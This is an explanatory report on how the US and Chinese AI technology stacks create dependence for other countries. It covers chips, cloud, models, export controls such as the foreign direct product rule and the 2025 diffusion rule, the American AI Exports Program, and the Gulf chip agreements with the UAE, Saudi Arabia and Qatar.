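# US and Chinese AI technology blocs, and how countries try to keep access to both

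## What an AI technology stack is and how a country becomes tied to one

An AI technology stack is the set of layers an AI service needs to run: chips, data centres and cloud computing, software, models and applications. American and Chinese companies dominate most of these layers, and their governments restrict what the companies may sell abroad and who may buy it. Other countries have begun to gather into blocs whose AI supply and rules centre on either the United States or China. Each government now leads its own international grouping. The United States launched Pax Silica, which deals with AI supply chains, in December 2025, and China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026.

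Many countries would rather keep buying from both the United States and China, but a foreign government can order a supplier to stop selling to them. During 2026, Washington and Beijing began to extend that power from hardware to AI models. How much such an order would hurt depends on which layers of the stack a country buys abroad, and on whether it has the technology itself or only rents access to it.

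### The layers and their suppliers

The bottom layer of the stack is the accelerator, a chip built for AI computation. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, covers five designers that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Four are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one is Chinese (Huawei, with its Ascend series). Nvidia alone supplies over 60% of the total, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The American companies do not make their own chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

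Companies such as Dell and Supermicro in the United States, or Inspur in China, build the chips into servers, and operators run the servers in data centres. Most customers rent this hardware by the hour as cloud computing. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes that rental market as highly concentrated in Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, followed by Alibaba and Tencent of China. Drivers, compilers and code libraries form a layer between the chip and the model. Nvidia's CUDA is the standard for this layer, and Huawei's CANN is the main Chinese rival.

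Users get access to models in two ways. With service access, the supplier runs the model and the customer's software sends it requests through an API, an interface to the supplier's computers. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini work this way. With custody, the customer downloads the model's trained parameters, called weights, and runs them on a machine of its choosing. These open-weight models include Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma from the US, and Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi from China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) judge in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight releases.

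Applications are the products that officials and citizens use directly, such as chatbots, translation tools and coding assistants. American examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and ByteDance's Doubao is a Chinese one. Local firms and ministries can build at this level too, and a buying country has the most say here. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that under American "sovereign AI" offers, partner countries decide how a system is configured and what rules govern its use, while the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud stay American in origin or control.

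### How a purchase becomes dependence

A government that buys a cluster of accelerators and rents further capacity from a cloud company could, on the day it signs, have gone elsewhere for much the same price. Switching becomes harder over time, without anyone deciding that it should. The government's engineers write and tune their code for that family of chips, and moving to another would mean rewriting parts of the code, retesting all of it and accepting slower results in the meantime. Records, logs and adapted models accumulate in one company's storage, behind its security and login systems. Staff learn the company's tools, and new recruits arrive having learned them too. A multi-year contract, which probably earned a discount, makes leaving early expensive. The total money, time and performance lost by moving is called the switching cost.

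Upkeep adds to a country's dependence on its suppliers. A failed accelerator needs a matching replacement, and a security hole in a driver needs a patch from whoever wrote the driver. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that even a model a country fully controls at launch can drift back into foreign dependence through continuous updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services. They also distinguish where data is stored from who manages the machines that hold it, because governments tend to confuse the two. Data localisation requires only that data stay inside the country, so a foreign company may well manage the machines.

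The last tie is legal, because advanced American chips carry conditions that continue after the sale. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued guidance on when these chips need an export licence. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain that sellers need one for any customer whose head office, or whose ultimate parent's head office, is in China or another country on the same restricted list, even if the customer itself is located elsewhere. The guidance also covers chips already in use. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules need not stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice from BIS", which means BIS can withdraw this assurance.

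Commercial lock-in and political control differ, though the same purchase often brings both. Lock-in is how hard it is for the buyer to switch suppliers. The supplier can exploit it by raising prices, but still wants to keep the customer. Political control is a government's power to make the supplier stop serving the buyer, whatever the supplier wants. A ministry that sends a few thousand requests a day to a foreign API may have hardly any lock-in, since a competitor's API would do nearly as well, but it could still lose its service overnight. A ministry that has built forty applications around a downloaded model would struggle to change models, but no government can take away its copy. Remedies for one problem often do little for the other. For example, a cheaper exit clause does not help much if every alternative supplier is subject to the same government.

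Vendors have an interest in blurring what sovereignty means. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, which lets them define the term themselves. It compares these deals with the concessions that American and British oil companies held in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The analogy is loose, as the paper admits, because the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies come to sell one. But it rightly draws attention to whether a contract passes any skill or technology to the buyer.

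### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the standard account of how commercial ties turn into state power. In their account, a newcomer to a network gains most by connecting to whoever already has the most connections, so a few nodes become hubs. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, not coercion. To displace a hub, a rival has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move together.

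Their main case is SWIFT, the messaging cooperative near Brussels through which banks send one another payment instructions. European banks and American competitors of the First National City Bank of New York set it up in 1973, in part because they feared depending on that bank's system. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT by 1977. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and it had become the kind of system its founders had feared depending on. A shared alternative to American or Chinese AI supply could create a similar dependence.

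A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through to learn what its adversaries are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut someone off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies capable of giving the order. The United States met both requirements in finance as long as its European allies agreed, so it could both surveil and exclude. On the internet, it had jurisdiction over the big companies and the legal means to extract information from them, but no institution that could demand another state's removal from the network, so it used the internet for surveillance but not to cut states off.

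Liberal theorists of interdependence, chiefly Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had instead expected networks to have several hubs, dependence to run in both directions, and imbalances to shrink with time. AI supports this view a little, since American chip designers depend on a factory in Taiwan. Farrell and Newman also say that their own theory does not fit goods that many sellers offer and that need no common network. Accelerators are far from fitting that description. Open-weight models come closer, because a user can copy one and never need to deal with its maker again.

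### The foreign direct product rule

For chips, the foreign direct product rule is the legal mechanism that the theory requires. Even without it, American export controls apply well beyond the United States. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything inside the United States, American goods wherever they are, and foreign goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the item's value, usually 25%, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned destinations.

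The foreign direct product rule depends on the tools used to make a product rather than on its American content. If a Korean firm designs an accelerator and a Taiwanese factory makes it with no American parts, the rule can still apply. The design may be the direct product of listed American software or technology, or the factory or a major piece of its equipment may be the product of such technology. The chip must also be advanced enough to appear on the control list. Chipmakers use American design software and machinery so widely that a buyer can assume nearly any leading accelerator is covered.

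The rule now covers more destinations. When Washington brought advanced computing chips under it in October 2022, the new provisions applied only to exports to China and other highly controlled countries, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). By April 2026, the advanced computing provision covered goods bound for anywhere in the world. BIS distinguishes between an item that is "subject to" the regulations and one that requires a licence, which depends on other provisions about the product, the place and the customer. Goods bound for a buyer in Nairobi or Jakarta are already subject to the regulations, and Washington can change whether they need a licence by amending a rule. The buyer's contract with the supplier offers no protection against such a change.

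The regulations are more lenient with software in one respect, because they exclude published information and software. Model weights that anyone can download would ordinarily count as published, but weights that stay on a company's own servers do not. This exclusion is a good part of why using a model as a service carries such different political risks from using a copy of it.

### How concentrated supply is

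Governments that worry about this usually respond by building data centres at home. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much control this gives them. During 2024 they ran a standard query for each of 193 countries through Perplexity, an AI search tool, followed up with ordinary searches, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion. They looked for each project's operator, the company that runs the site or provides the cloud service. Few projects publish their computing capacity, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in.

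| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI project value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but these account for about half of the total value. Confirmed domestic operators account for only 11%. The study's weakest point is the large share of value with no known operator. This probably makes the American figure too low, since American firms account for about 75% of the value of projects whose operator is known. The Chinese figure is surely too low as well, since public information about data centres in China is scarce.

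As of late 2024, few countries had both American and Chinese operators at this layer. By value, American firms were the only operators from either power in 26 countries, and Chinese firms were the only ones in eight. Both appeared in five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim some legal authority over. They take an outside figure of 54% for capacity on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which comes to about 76%. The estimate is rough because it combines a measure of capacity with a measure of spending, and some of that spending is on sites that haven't been built yet. If the 75% share also held for the unknown operators, the total would be nearly 90%. The host country has a legal claim too, and which claim prevails depends on enforcement, the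 company and any agreements between the two governments.

The *Sovereign AI Index*, launched in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks AI projects that governments back in the name of independence. It covers projects since December 2022 outside the United States and China that have material government support, a stated national purpose and real spending. Where budgets are public, the minimum is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. When the index launched, about 70% of the projects had a foreign partner. By the August update, the share was about 63%, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Four-fifths of the projects with foreign partners, or roughly half of all the projects, involved an American company. Nvidia supplied the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

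CNAS counts as a partner anyone whose technology a project critically needs. Buying Nvidia chips is enough, so the term can suggest a closer relationship than exists. The 37% of projects without a foreign partner are those that disclose none, but a new data centre has to buy chips from someone even if it does not name the supplier. The fall from 70% to 63% may therefore reflect less disclosure as much as more independence. CNAS argues that a national data centre built to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer" of American technology to another.

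The choice of models is more mixed. By mid-2026 the index held 184 projects in 67 countries, and CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that three-fifths of the foreign models that governments had built on were American, with Llama the most common. China's Qwen, absent before 2025, is now used in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. About 40% of model projects build a model from scratch, partly for fear of being cut off from foreign ones, but all of these models lag far behind the leading ones.

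The common claim that the United States and China hold 90% of the world's AI computing comes from Epoch AI's estimate that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%. The underlying dataset, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes, covered only 10–20% of global capacity, although its compilers thought the proportions were broadly representative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported a somewhat lower combined share in October 2026. Using customs records and production data, it found that 72% of AI computing since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Smuggling makes China's share harder to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing through 2025.

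Counting chips by location also understates the American position, because American companies own many chips abroad. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. China has little hardware to offer buyers who want a second supplier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. In December 2024 BIS, the US export control agency, added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need.

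### A worked example

A ministry in a country outside both blocs might download Qwen and adapt it to the national language. It might run the model on Nvidia accelerators in a data centre in the capital that an American cloud company owns and operates, and have its own programmers write the application. The ministry would appear to have diversified, with a Chinese model, American machines and a domestic site.

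| Layer | Who could interrupt it | What would stop, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Washington | New and replacement chips, from the next shipment. Installed ones keep working, so the shortage builds over months or years |
| Data centre and cloud | Washington, through the operator; the host government, through the site | The whole service, within days or even hours |
| Software | Washington | Patches and new versions. Installed copies run on and age over months |
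| Model | Beijing, for future versions only | Nothing at once. The downloaded copy has no expiry date |
| Application | Neither, unless it calls a foreign API | That one function, possibly the same day |

The timings are inferences from the rules and from one large precedent. In June 2026, an American licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide at short notice. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as proof that even allies can lose access to a model service within days. A cloud account is also a service. The operator can close it from head office, and the ministry would lose the use of machines a few kilometres away.

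The host government has jurisdiction over the building, and it could order the operator to keep operating or send in the police. But the company's engineers hold the administrative passwords, and the company would then have to disobey either the host government or its own. Most of its business is likely to be outside the host country, which would give it a reason to side with its own government.

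Surveillance also depends on who operates the system. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. Washington could therefore get data through an American operator, while Beijing gets none from a downloaded Chinese model running on someone else's computers, as long as nothing in the system reports back to the developer.

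Small changes to the arrangement would change which powers each government holds. If the ministry had used Qwen through Alibaba's API, Beijing would be able to see the traffic and cut off access the same day. If the ministry had asked Alibaba or Huawei to run the data centre, the Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence, because the customer's head office is in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* confirms that this applies even if the data centre is in Singapore, Malaysia or the Emirates. American rules therefore restrict Chinese operators of American chips much more than they restrict the use of Chinese models on those chips.

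Owning and running the servers itself would help the ministry most. Washington would lose its fastest means of pressure and keep only the slower ones, so the ministry would have months to find other hardware instead of days. Short of that, the ministry could keep a second copy of the adapted model and look for somewhere else to run it. Copying the model is easy, but in many countries it would be hard to find enough spare accelerators nearby with an operator that does not also answer to Washington.

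## American export terms: the 2025 diffusion rule, export packages and the Gulf agreements

A government that wants to own its servers rather than rent them still has to buy accelerators that Washington can refuse to license. In January 2025 the United States published a rule capping how much AI computing power most countries could import. The next administration dropped it four months later. It has since offered chips through deals with individual governments and promotes packages of American technology, from chips to applications. The Gulf states were the first to sign such deals, and their agreements are the best evidence of what a buyer gives up in return.

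### Rationing by country

Before 2025, American sellers needed a licence to ship advanced accelerators to China and more than forty other countries, including the Gulf states. The Biden administration thought this left two gaps. Resellers in other countries were passing chips on to China, and governments with money and cheap energy might attract so much computing that the most advanced AI development would move abroad. In its last week in office, the administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed the requirement for some countries and companies. Commentators called the resulting groups of countries tiers.

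| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies | No quota | No licence for companies with head offices there, on security conditions |
| Middle | About 150 others, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | A national quota, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators | Licence needed |
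| Third | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Licence needed, and normally refused | Licence needed, and normally refused |

The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

The rule allowed each middle-tier country to import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 790 million through 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800, so the quota equalled roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington. For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis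 during 2024.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year and chips belonging to approved operators did not count towards the quota. A company with its head office in a first-tier country could apply for one worldwide approval, provided it kept at least 75% of its AI computing in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. With that approval, Microsoft could have built a large data centre near Jakarta without using any of Indonesia's quota. An Indonesian company buying the same chips would have used up the quota or needed a different approval with its own limits and security rules. The quota therefore mainly restricted buyers who wanted to own their hardware, and would have had little effect on a ministry willing to rent from an American cloud.

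The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those trained abroad on American chips. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there was little point in restricting a model when anyone could download one at least as good. Each stronger open release, including Chinese ones, would therefore have reduced the number of closed models under control. The rule applied to copies of the weights but not to API access, which Washington did not restrict until June 2026.

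Allies objected at once. The rule placed ten members of the European Union in the first tier and left out the other seventeen, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. The European Commission replied that it was in America's own interest to let the whole Union buy chips without limits, and Poland and Switzerland protested at being left out. Nvidia argued that the quotas would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. This argument was weak for chips, because Huawei had few accelerators to spare for export and still has few. It was stronger for models and cloud services, which China can supply in quantity, and for goodwill, because the rule put governments that had thought of themselves as close partners of the United States in a lower tier.

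The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. President Trump arrived in Riyadh that day, and most of the rule's obligations were due to take effect two days later. One of BIS's reasons was the harm to relations with dozens of second-tier countries. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued that November, removed it and introduced new restrictions.

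Under the new rule, sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged these countries to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Lutnick can add other countries to the list. The requirement does not apply if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and files certain reports. A data centre anywhere in the world also needs a licence if it supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries, although commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

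The quotas are gone, but licensing remains and still favours American operators over local owners. Buyers have also lost predictability. In January 2025 a government in the middle tier could look up how many chips its country was allowed, but now that depends on what it can negotiate and whether the Commerce Secretary adds the country to a list.

### The American AI Exports Program

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025. It required the Commerce Department to set up what became the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer complete AI systems to foreign buyers with government backing. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that advised the department on the design, the program aims to make the United States the world's supplier of AI, bring partners into an American-led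 system and counter Chinese influence. A later order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, so the program appears in recent announcements as the American SI Exports Program.

The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) lists five parts of a "full-stack" package: AI hardware, systems for preparing and labelling data, models, cybersecurity, and applications for particular sectors or uses. The likely suppliers are the major American companies at each layer. For data labelling, Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* gives Scale AI and Meta as examples. A hospital network, for example, would get the hardware, model, security and diagnostic software from one group of sellers under one offer.

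DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026) explains that each consortium needs a single anchor member and must disclose its links to countries of concern. Foreign companies may join, within limits. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, at least 51% of a package's hardware value should in principle be American-made, and its models should come from companies that Americans own and control. Consortia may not include Chinese companies or Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi.

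The 51% test is odd for an industry whose best chips are mostly made in Taiwan. The result depends largely on whether the Commerce Department counts design as well as fabrication, and it has wide latitude on this because it published no scoring criteria. GPPi notes that the department chooses consortia largely at its own discretion, based on a loose idea of the national interest, which leaves room for favouritism.

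A foreign "national champion" can apply to be the lead supplier of hardware, infrastructure or models, but only in its home country. GPPi's example is Mistral, the French AI developer, which could provide the model in a package for France if American companies provided the layers around it. Mistral could not use this exemption to be the lead model supplier in a package for Morocco.

All these rules apply to the seller. The programme's published conditions do not forbid a ministry that buys a package from downloading Qwen and running it on other machines. But the cost of running two systems might well discourage this, especially once the ministry has trained its staff on the first.

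Commerce was due to ask for proposals for the programme by 21 October 2025 but did so only on 1 April 2026, with a deadline of 30 June. By April it had split the programme between two types of consortium. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) distinguishes "pre-set" consortia, which must cover every layer and keep a standing offer open, from "on-demand" consortia, which form around a particular deal and need only the layers that deal requires. The April call was for pre-set consortia.

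The US AI export program drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said the number was three times the department's estimate. But GPPi cites former Commerce officials who had expected far more. The count is weak evidence of success or failure, since an application costs a large company little and does not commit any foreign buyer to anything.

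Commerce designated the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, about two months later than its own timetable implied for the last applicants. Nineteen companies anchor them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes Salesforce's package, which runs on the company's own cloud architecture, on American infrastructure, and combines its own models with those of other developers to power AI agents. A customer would own no hardware and hold no model weights. Applications for on-demand deals opened on 30 November.

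American commercial diplomats show foreign governments what officials call a menu of designated packages. Consortia also get quicker export-control reviews and help applying for federal finance. Commerce has not promised to approve their licences, and designation does not guarantee a sale.

Public financing for American AI exports is more limited than talk of a global campaign suggests. IFP counts about $305 billion in lending authority over six years at the two most likely sources, the US International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank. That has to cover energy, transport and everything else the two agencies support, and it is less than half of what the big American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. The agencies can still help at the margin, because a loan guarantee lowers the buyer's borrowing costs and political risk insurance can bring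 private lenders into a country they would otherwise avoid. The shortage of staff may be worse than the shortage of money, since officials at both Commerce and State have warned that they lack the people to carry out the work.

It is unclear whether the programme changes anything, because American companies already sell AI in most of the world and may attach a government label to deals they had already planned. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that Washington should use it as economic statecraft instead of approving what industry would pursue anyway. IFP would direct the money to places where American companies are weak or face Chinese rivals, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and away from Europe and the Gulf. Supporting exports to Brazil and Indonesia would be hard to reconcile with the November chip rule, which put both countries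 on the list of risky destinations the same day that Commerce announced its first packages.

The timing may be a coincidence. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of saying, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. GPPi had already suggested in August that the administration was divided between promoting exports and controlling them. Foreign buyers have to deal with both policies at once.

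### The Gulf agreements

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sided with the United States before any of these rules existed. The company is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms, and American officials saw both as reasons to withhold chips. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out its Chinese hardware. The company sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security assurances that the American and Emirati governments had helped negotiate.

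G42 paid for its own switch to American technology more than a year before it was rewarded, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest AI site planned outside the United States, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

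The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said in 2025 that the Emirati investment would pay for American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. It also said that the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with protections against diverting chips. The terms therefore cover the UAE's foreign ties, regulation and investment as well as the hardware.

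Press reports in May 2025 put the UAE's preliminary allowance at 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The licences actually granted were much smaller. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and gave the same allowance to HUMAIN, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had launched that May. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

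These allowances are still generous compared with the diffusion rule they replaced. A GB300 scores more than twice as high as an H100 on that rule's measure, so G42's allowance alone would have exceeded the basic quota for the whole of the UAE. G42 could have applied for a larger allowance under the old rule as an approved national operator, but on the same terms Washington had set for everyone.

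Saudi Arabia's plans are as large as the UAE's, but less of the capacity is visible. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) reports that HUMAIN aims for about 6 gigawatts by 2034 and that Nvidia planned to ship 18,000 advanced chips for a 500-megawatt project with the company. A GB300 draws roughly 2 to 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of power for servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, 18,000 chips would need about 40 megawatts, under a tenth of the project's capacity. The full 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorised would need less than a fifth.

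Qatar's agreement of November 2026 has the clearest written terms. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies run. Buyers must meet rules on physical and remote access to the chips and on checking who their customers are, and BIS will monitor compliance continuously. Commerce says its earlier deals in the region had similar security terms.

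How the chips are divided matters as much as the total, because Washington keeps only its slower means of pressure over those that national companies own. American companies would operate two-thirds of Qatar's chips and, if the early reports were right, four-fifths of the UAE's. The rest go to national companies. Large-scale ownership is what the diffusion rule made hardest for countries like the Gulf states, and they have now obtained a limited amount of it.

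Khazna, G42's data-centre company, completed the first two buildings of the UAE–US AI campus in December 2026, nineteen months after the campus was announced. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, puts their combined capacity at 200 megawatts, which is 4% of the planned total. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before normal use. The two buildings could hold roughly 80,000 to 100,000 GB300s, more than twice the number Commerce authorised for G42 in November 2025. Filling them therefore requires licences in the names of the American partners, or later ones for G42.

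War has also changed the project. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map that appeared to show its site. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. According to the people who spoke to Reuters, Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the campus across several locations and are considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

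None of this involved an export licence. Tying its computing to American companies made the UAE less likely to be cut off by Washington, but it also created a risk that an enemy of the United States would treat the UAE's data centres as American. The region still has its energy and capital, and Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, still considers it well placed. But a country that joins one side's supply chain has to take into account the cost of protecting it.

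### Why buyers accept

Washington's first argument is about preventing chip diversion. IFP points out that an American company operating chips abroad can check who its customers are, keep records of how they use the chips and revoke access if necessary, whereas a company that ships the hardware to a buyer loses sight of it. The second argument is that the American offer is better. Even GPPi, which is wary of the programme, accepts this. Third, IFP thinks the United States has a temporary opportunity to persuade countries to build on its technology before they build on China's, after which switching costs would discourage them from leaving.

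American advocates are fairly open about the dependence that cloud exports create. IFP lists "stickiness" among the merits of cloud services, since subscriptions align a seller's success with "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". It also presents the power to revoke access as a security feature, but this is the power that a buyer has most reason to fear, because the same technology that lets Washington shut out a Chinese military customer also lets it shut out the host government.

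Gulf governments accept the American terms because they want an income after oil and more influence, not only a dependable supply of AI. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* describes their hope that selling both energy and large-scale computing will give them new leverage over partners. Zalayat (2026) observes that the Gulf depends on American chips, while the United States and China both need more electricity, which the Gulf can supply. Liberal theorists of trade expected this kind of mutual dependence, but the Gulf is more exposed, because a cloud company that loses a site in Abu Dhabi can build in Texas, while an Emirati company that loses access to Nvidia's chips has no comparable supplier.

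Smaller or poorer countries have more ordinary reasons to accept a package. They don't have to buy chips, software and security separately from many sellers, and they may get cheap credit. A government with few AI engineers might reasonably prefer a system that works now to an independent one it couldn't staff. IFP reports that many governments have large ambitions but no clear idea of what they need AI for. This makes a ready-made offer attractive, but it also makes the machines more likely to sit idle.

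Gulf states still hedge after accepting American terms. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes governments that use different suppliers for different layers of the AI stack. The UAE accepted American conditions on G42's relationships while investing in Mistral and experimenting with model designs derived from Alibaba's, and Saudi Arabia kept Chinese technology links while working with American firms. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* treats China as a viable alternative for AI platforms and infrastructure in both countries, despite G42's divestment. That seems right for platforms but is hard to believe for infrastructure on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus, given Huawei's small output.

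The Emirati experiments are also hard to reconcile with a promise to cut AI ties with China, unless the promise covers companies, equipment and investment but not downloaded models, which seems to be how it works in practice. A downloaded model leaves no continuing tie for an American inspector to object to. The UAE has therefore kept access to Chinese AI in the form that is cheapest and hardest to police. Washington could still close the gap by banning Chinese models in a future chip licence, as it already does in the export packages it promotes.

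### Dependence, and proposals for smaller packages

GPPi offers two readings of the export programme. In one, the administration has not settled what the programme is for and has left industry to supply the strategy. In the other, the programme is a tough trade policy tool. Washington could make access to restricted chips conditional on buying American technology at every other layer of the AI stack, or offer concessions on unrelated disputes to governments that choose American AI over Chinese or domestic products. GPPi thinks both readings are partly true. So far the evidence for conditional access comes from the Gulf, not the programme. The UAE had to change its relations with China to get chips, but it negotiated that with the White House before the programme existed.

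Europe worries less about being denied access than about depending more on American suppliers. GPPi warns that taking the exemption could tie national champions more closely to American supply chains, because each would supply one component of a system that otherwise comes from American companies. It still does not advise Europeans to stay out, since Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens could all gain sales by joining consortia, and Europe cannot realistically escape every dependency. It recommends deciding layer by layer where to build, where to pool effort with countries in the same position, and where to knowingly accept an American supplier. This is sensible, but it leaves open the hardest choice, which is whether to accept worse technology for now in exchange for the greater freedom that non-American suppliers would give Europe.

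IFP wants the programme to succeed but reaches a similar diagnosis. "Most countries want American technology, but not American dependency," it writes, and it expects governments such as Brazil's, Indonesia's and Nigeria's to keep hedging. It proposes smaller and more varied packages, because data-centre-sized offers exclude many poorer countries and leave them to Chinese vendors, who can bundle a modest number of chips with other equipment. As a warning, it cites a 1-gigawatt project by Microsoft and G42 in Kenya that reportedly stalled. It would also let large American companies apply without a consortium, and would judge the programme by how heavily customers use the data centres and whether they renew their contracts, instead of by the sums announced.

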